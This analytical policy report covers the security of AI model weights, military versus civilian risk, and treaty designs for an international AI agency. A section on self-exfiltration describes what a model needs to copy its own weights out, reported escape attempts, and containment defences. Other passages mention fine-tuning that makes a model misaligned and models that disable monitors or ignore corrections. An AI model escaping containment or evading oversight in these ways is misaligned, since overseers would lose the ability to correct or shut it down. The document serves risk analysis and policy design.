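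Some experts RAND interviewed considered these limits on connection speed extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. Both groups may be right about different systems. A slow connection can serve a classified analysis tool with a few thousand users, but not a chatbot with hundreds of millions. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized one can hold 2 terabytes.

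### Which models attract states

A foreign intelligence agency has obvious reasons to steal a model that helps an army plan operations, especially if developers trained it on classified documents. Military purpose could therefore raise the risk by attracting more capable attackers. But states have strong reasons to steal civilian models too. Thiergart and colleagues envisage level 5 mainly for an AI company that has almost automated its own research. That company's model could help a rival state build even more capable ones.

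A public service also gives rivals a way to copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, developers train their own model on another model's answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Rivals would find this much harder with a model on a classified network, because they could not send it questions.

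Secret research methods are harder to protect than weights or answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee could reveal some of them in a brief conversation. A state that learned them could build a similar model, so an army that protected its weights might still lose its advantage.

Armed forces have security tools that companies lack. They can vet staff through government clearances, while Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies could vet theirs well enough for level 5 without government help. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also certifies encryption devices for government use to a higher standard than Thiergart and colleagues require of companies. But a classified network does not automatically reach level 5, because the draft standard is meant to add to existing government requirements, including those for the secret networks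 on which the Pentagon runs commercial models.

### The least protected copy

If a developer sells the same weights to an army and to the public, a thief can steal either copy. When the two thefts are independent of each other:

*chance of theft = 1 − (1 − chance for civilian copy) × (1 − chance for military copy)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model's civilian copy in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing its military copy. The chance that they steal at least one copy is 10.9%. Perfect security on the military network would lower that only to 10%, while halving the risk to the civilian copy would lower it to about 6%. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection.

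If a civilian model is later trained for military use, a thief who takes the civilian weights does not get what the model learned in that training, but may still get most of its capabilities. EdgeRunner 20B is an extreme case. OpenAI had published the weights of the civilian model it came from, so keeping the military version secret protects only what EdgeRunner AI added.

A military copy of a model can also be less protected than a civilian one. An army that installed a model on vehicles or at a forward base would risk an enemy capturing the hardware. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon avoids this risk.

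### The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

The US government has already lost some of its most dangerous software despite strict secrecy. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained them. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used that flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft.

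Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, four weeks after EternalBlue was released, hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

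In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to spread and caused more than $10 billion in damage. The NSA had built EternalBlue for espionage, but the victims of the two attacks included hospitals, factories and shipping companies.

The CIA had a similar failure in 2016, when an employee took material about its hacking tools from a closed network. WikiLeaks began to publish it in March 2017. An internal CIA review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure would be enough for 17 copies of the 2-terabyte model. The review acknowledged that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had obtained the material and not published it.

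These leaks show that secrecy doesn't reliably protect dangerous software, but we can't tell from them how often it fails. Agencies may keep many other tools safe without outsiders knowing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public.

Model weights are much larger than hacking tools, so limits on outgoing data protect them better. A 10-megabyte tool would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, while the weights would take six months. But a stolen model could do more lasting damage than a stolen tool. Microsoft's patch protected every computer that installed it from EternalBlue, whereas a model that is good at hacking could look for new flaws after people had patched the old ones.

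### Models that copy themselves

A model could also escape on its own by copying its weights to outside computers and running there independently, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The model would need access to its own weights, a connection that could carry them out, and enough outside hardware to run on. A chatbot normally has no more access to the file containing its weights than its users do. A 2-terabyte model would need at least ten AI chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and it would have to keep using them without being cut off.

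CNAS lists self-exfiltration among the failures that may be difficult or impossible to reverse, along with a misaligned model corrupting the development of its successors. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the operators lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down, and it would keep running even if they switched off their own data centre. Police who trace a stolen model can arrest the thief, but with an escaped model there might be nobody to arrest, and it could make further copies of itself.

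According to CNAS, researchers have already observed models trying to copy themselves to external systems without permission. CNAS judged that, as recently as 2025, models lacked the hacking skill and autonomy to succeed against reasonably well-defended systems. That judgment is less reassuring now, because in 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach led to new worries about containment (Baeza Garcia, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, 2026). Expert assessments and tests had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack (Barry, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). But an escape would require more than breaking into a server.

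A model on an isolated network has no connection through which to escape. Isolation can fail if somebody connects the network by mistake, as testers did when they gave Claude models access to the real internet. Limits on outgoing data would still slow the model down, as they would a human thief. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against theft and escape to overlap substantially, although their draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models. Thiergart also warns that containment could only delay an AI system far more capable than people.

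A model that analyses intelligence is easier to isolate than one that attacks foreign networks, because the attacking model needs a connection to its targets. CNAS thinks national security users may face this problem first, since they are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest offensive hacking skills. They could reduce the danger by keeping the weights on separate computers and letting only short text commands out. A 1-megabit connection could carry about a thousand 100-byte commands a second, which should be plenty for most operations.

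Civilian developers' research agents may work close to the model weights to train and test new models, so an outside connection can be more dangerous on a developer's network than on a military network where the agent never comes near the weights.

### Whether purpose changes the risk

Military purpose can raise or lower the chance of theft, depending on who attacks and where copies of the weights are stored. If foreign agencies were twice as likely to attack a military model but a fifth as likely to succeed, theft would be 60% less likely than for a civilian model. That advantage would matter most for a model stored only on well-protected military networks. The models that the Pentagon has announced for its classified networks come from commercial developers, which hold the same or closely related weights on their own systems. For these models, the developer's security probably matters more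 than the military's.

The consequences of theft depend even less on whether the model has a military or civilian purpose. If the weights are the same, the thief gets the same capabilities from either copy and decides what to connect the model to. A military version might already refuse less, but a thief can remove refusals from a civilian one. The military version might also reveal classified information, which would be a serious loss for the army but would not in itself make the stolen model harder to control.

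The theft of a military model would be much more dangerous if an army had trained it to be better at cyberattacks than any civilian model, because the thief would gain an ability that was not available elsewhere. The theft of an equally capable unreleased model from a civilian developer would be just as dangerous.

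## What this means for exempting military AI from an international agency

Armed forces often run the same models as companies, so an international agency with authority over only civilian AI would indirectly reduce some, but not all, of the military risk. The size of the reduction would depend on how the agency's founding treaty defined "military" and on whether its rules covered training, use or both.

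### The case for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators hold AI developers to minimum safety standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The idea comes partly from aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can bar airlines based in countries whose oversight falls short.

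They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI:

- **Industry leads.** Private companies produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022. US companies invested about $47 billion in AI that year, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.
- **Civilian regulation is feasible.** All the leading AI states were already discussing domestic rules in 2023, and aviation and shipping offered working examples of international ones.
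- **Arms control is slow and often fails.** Rules for companies should not have to wait for an agreement on weapons.

Trager and colleagues suspect that military AI is less safe than civilian AI, and none of these reasons implies otherwise. Armed forces control most of the world's most dangerous capabilities, and competition between them can be much more severe than between companies. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, went ahead with the first nuclear test although they believed there was a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. States trailing in a race may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. Trager and colleagues therefore consider it urgent to regulate military AI and want governments to pursue this alongside civilian regulation.

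They also expect civilian rules to help indirectly. Armed forces rely on civilian technology, so safety rules for companies could become the standard for judging military AI. Inspectors could develop their methods on civilian models first.

### How those reasons look in late 2026

Companies still lead frontier AI development, and even the Pentagon gets its frontier models from them. An agency that oversaw only companies would therefore cover most frontier training.

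The pessimism about arms control also looks justified. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They still think arms control is worth pursuing for AI, but concede that greater transparency about military AI currently seems an "insurmountable hurdle".

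The evidence on feasibility is more mixed. Civilian rules have advanced further than military ones, since the EU now regulates general-purpose models and the UN has a scientific panel on AI. But neither is close to a worldwide system of certification, because EU law applies only to those who do business or use AI in the EU, and the UN panel can only write reports.

The hope that armies would adopt civilian standards has partly come true, because OpenAI supplied the Pentagon with models it had safety-trained. The benefit of that training comes with the weights, but an army does not automatically adopt civilian practices for testing and supervision.

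The assumption that an agency can tell civilian and military AI apart has aged worst. Trager and colleagues' two tests, based on who built a model and what it is used for, give conflicting results for a commercial model on a classified network. They would also conflict for a model that a defence ministry built and later lent to a health service.

A treaty would also have to specify whether it exempted the whole model or only its military deployment. If any military use exempted the whole model, a developer could avoid the agency's rules by selling to one defence ministry, and the public would lose protection too. If the treaty exempted only the deployment, the developer would still have to follow its training rules, and the army would benefit from them.

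### The exclusions in EU and UN rules

The EU AI Act exempts deployments, excluding AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). *Recital 24* justifies this on the legal grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. It does not argue that military systems are less likely to fail.

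It also explains what happens to systems with more than one purpose.

| Case | What the Act covers |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | Nothing |
| A company sells a system for both military and civilian use | The company must comply, but the Act does not restrict military use |
| An army adopts a system sold for civilian use | Civilian use, but not the army's use |
| Police or civilians use a system built for an army | Their use, and they must make sure the system complies |

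*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites a lawyer at the research group Lexify who said that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objected that checks at this stage come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model. This matters for misalignment because what went wrong in training may not be apparent from the finished model.

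The boundary is also hard to apply. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is difficult to distinguish from public security, which it doesn't exclude. A system that tracks terrorism suspects could serve both an intelligence agency and the police. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* adds to the confusion by describing exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for the excluded purposes, which makes the exemption depend on a system's design rather than its use.

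The Act's military exclusion applies to AI systems, while developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. On the most natural reading, a company that offers a frontier model in the EU must meet those duties even if armies also use the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through a download, a cloud service or another company's application as an offer. The duties would not apply to a model that a defence ministry trained for itself and never offered to anyone.

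The Act also does not cover research and development before a model's release, and this gap may be just as important. The Commission treats some internal use as equivalent to a release, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers, but it is less clear whether this includes using agents only for AI research. An agency that copied the EU's rules could therefore miss some of the most dangerous civilian agents.

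The UN excludes military AI in fewer words. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up an annual dialogue for governments and others, and a panel of 40 experts to summarise AI research each year. Its preamble limits both to "the non-military domain". A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), specifically excluded the "development or use" of AI for military purposes, but the final text omits those words and does not define that domain.

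The panel can probably study misalignment in a commercial model that armies also run, as long as it does not examine their use of it. If such models were excluded, the panel could say little about the leading ones. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers military AI and affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI. The two resolutions leave a gap for accidents. If a commercial model failed in a military headquarters because of a flaw in its training, the panel might be unable to examine the best evidence of a problem that also affected civilians.

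### Rules that apply to training

An agreement can avoid the question of purpose by regulating how developers make a model. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on AI risk, drafted such an agreement in November 2025. Its rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. They are much stricter than those of a certification scheme because the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is safe.

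| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers must report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

A lower cap of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Larger groups of chips would have to be kept in facilities that governments had declared to the agreement's technical body.

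The draft has no military exception to these limits. Each government promises not to conduct a prohibited run itself and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, so a defence ministry could not avoid the ban by training a model in secret. The technical body could allow larger runs for activities it considered safe, but the draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

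Armed forces get different treatment only in how inspectors check compliance. At sensitive sites, the technical body could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues recognise that armies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but insist that inspectors still be able to rule out dangerous AI work there. They also worry that other countries would consider the lighter checks unfair.

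The draft is weaker on suspected cheating. Inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own military base. Scher and colleagues rely partly on national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect cheating when inspections are blocked, but they acknowledge that spying on work inside military facilities may not be feasible.

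No article limits what an army may do with a permitted model. Existing models could keep running, so an army could connect one to a targeting system without breaking the agreement. An appendix describes a hypothetical path towards the agreement, which might begin with the United States and China promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The agreement itself does not include that promise as an obligation.

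The limits would also miss most military fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb for the size of a training run is:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 training examples. Suppose that a defence ministry used the same number on a model with 1 trillion weights, and that each example had 500 tokens:

*6 × 1 trillion × 3 million = 1.8 × 10^19 operations*

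That is less than one five-hundredth of the amount that would trigger a report. A limit on operations is a reasonable way to control how capable models become, but a small training run could make a capable model deceptive without reaching the limit. A treaty could require tests after any fine-tuning for high-stakes use, but then the agency would again need to know the model's purpose.

### Why a model's purpose is hard to inspect

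Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, compare the problem with one that arose under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By their account, the treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, which caused little disruption.

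It worked because the difference that mattered was physical and hard for the missile's owner to disguise. A hospital's copy of an AI model and a targeting system's copy may differ only in their instructions, connections and permissions, which an operator can change within minutes after inspectors leave.

Fujimoto and Benz write that countries would have to agree on which parts of a military AI system to share, such as its weights, code, training data and logs. None of these could easily replace the neutron detector. The weights contain the model's capabilities but no record of where it runs, and an inspector could steal the model by copying them. Training data can indicate what an army is preparing for, though a general-purpose model may have little data specific to its eventual task. Logs are the best evidence of actual use, but they record the operations the army most wants to hide.

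Fujimoto and Benz do not think methods for examining a model's internal workings are mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a perfect method could show only what a model tends to do, not which weapon it will later control.

They see a discouraging precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Governments and companies worldwide do biological research, and much of it has both peaceful and military uses. AI has the same problems, and software is also intangible and changes quickly.

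The amount of computing is easier to check. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could allow the use of existing models while preventing large training runs. Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic without reading any of its data. These measurements are closer to the neutron detector, but they show how much computing is happening and perhaps whether it is training, not whom the model serves.

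Fujimoto and Benz propose studying whether limits on computing power could work for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in general ones, but have not tested this. But inspectors would first have to determine which chips were military, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. A small model with permission to fire weapons could also be more dangerous than a huge one in an archive.

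### Three possible designs

An agency could exempt military AI completely, apply common rules to all training while letting states regulate their own military use, or cover both training and military use. These options differ in which factors of expected harm they leave ungoverned and in how much they require armed forces to reveal.

| Design | What it leaves ungoverned in military AI | What armed forces must reveal |
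|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Access, supervision and size of harm, as well as any training by or for the military | Little or nothing |
| Common rules for training | Access, supervision, size of harm, and the faults that arise when an army installs a model | Large training runs, the computers used for them, and perhaps test results |
| Full coverage | Nothing on paper | Connections, permissions, approval procedures and logs |

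Full exemption would do the least damage when an army uses an unmodified commercial model. The agency's rules would have applied to the developer during training, so they could still lower the chance that the model acts harmfully. Rules on protecting weights would also help by covering the developer's copy. But the agency would have no influence over a military version that learned during fine-tuning to deceive its operators.

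The exemption would also give developers and governments a reason to call projects military. A defence ministry could pay a company to train a frontier model inside an exempt facility. If inspectors could not enter, they could not tell whether the company later sold the same model to the public. A treaty could reduce this problem by exempting military deployments but not training, and by requiring a company to have a model assessed before its first civilian use. Ajanovic's objection would remain, because the agency would see the model only after it had been trained.

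Both sides would also learn less from failures. An army would not have to report that its copy of a model had disabled a monitor or ignored a correction, even if millions of civilians used the same weights.

Common rules for training would address the part of the risk that depends least on whether a model's purpose is military or civilian. If every developer, including defence ministries, had to report large training runs, protect the weights and test for misalignment, no developer could avoid those requirements by labelling a project military. The rules would not determine whether an army let a model fire without approval, and they would do little to prevent malfunctions such as the Patriot's clock error.

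The secrecy required would depend on how closely the agency inspected military AI. Scher and colleagues want developers to report all the code and data for runs above 10^22 operations, and to give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data, even if classified. A defence ministry might accept a less intrusive arrangement in which a company trained the base model under international supervision and the ministry did the classified fine-tuning itself. National testers with security clearance could then run agreed tests, including some with military prompts, and report only the results. These tests would help detect misbehaviour that appears only in military situations, but other countries would have to trust the testers.

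Such tests would also have to be reliable. METR has doubts about Anthropic's methods, so an international certificate based on similar methods could be falsely reassuring. Rules for training would therefore be more useful if the agency could update them as testing improved.

**Full coverage** could do the most good because it would apply to the factors that military use changes most. In the earlier invented example, a weapons agent that could fire without approval was expected to cause $10 million of harm a year. A training rule that halved its chance of taking a harmful course would cut this to $5 million, while an effective requirement for approval of each strike would cut it to $100,000.

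But an agency could probably check the training rule more easily than the approval rule. If *q* is the chance that the army really follows the approval rule, then:

*expected harm = q × $100,000 + (1 − q) × $10,000,000*

For the approval rule to be better than a training rule that everyone obeys, *q* must be more than about 51%. A government might follow the approval rule in peacetime and abandon it in the first week of a war, when nobody could inspect its headquarters.

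Inspection can also create new dangers. Fujimoto and Benz discuss the objection that transparency may expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. For instance, an army that revealed its officers had 30 seconds to approve each strike would tell its enemy how quickly to send false targets to overwhelm them. The more useful the evidence is for judging human control, the more it could help an attacker.

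For these reasons, some rules on military use may have to begin as promises without inspections. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, which rivals used throughout the Cold War to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Governments could describe how they test military AI, or warn each other about a dangerous flaw in a model that both use. They could give such a warning without revealing what they had connected the model to.
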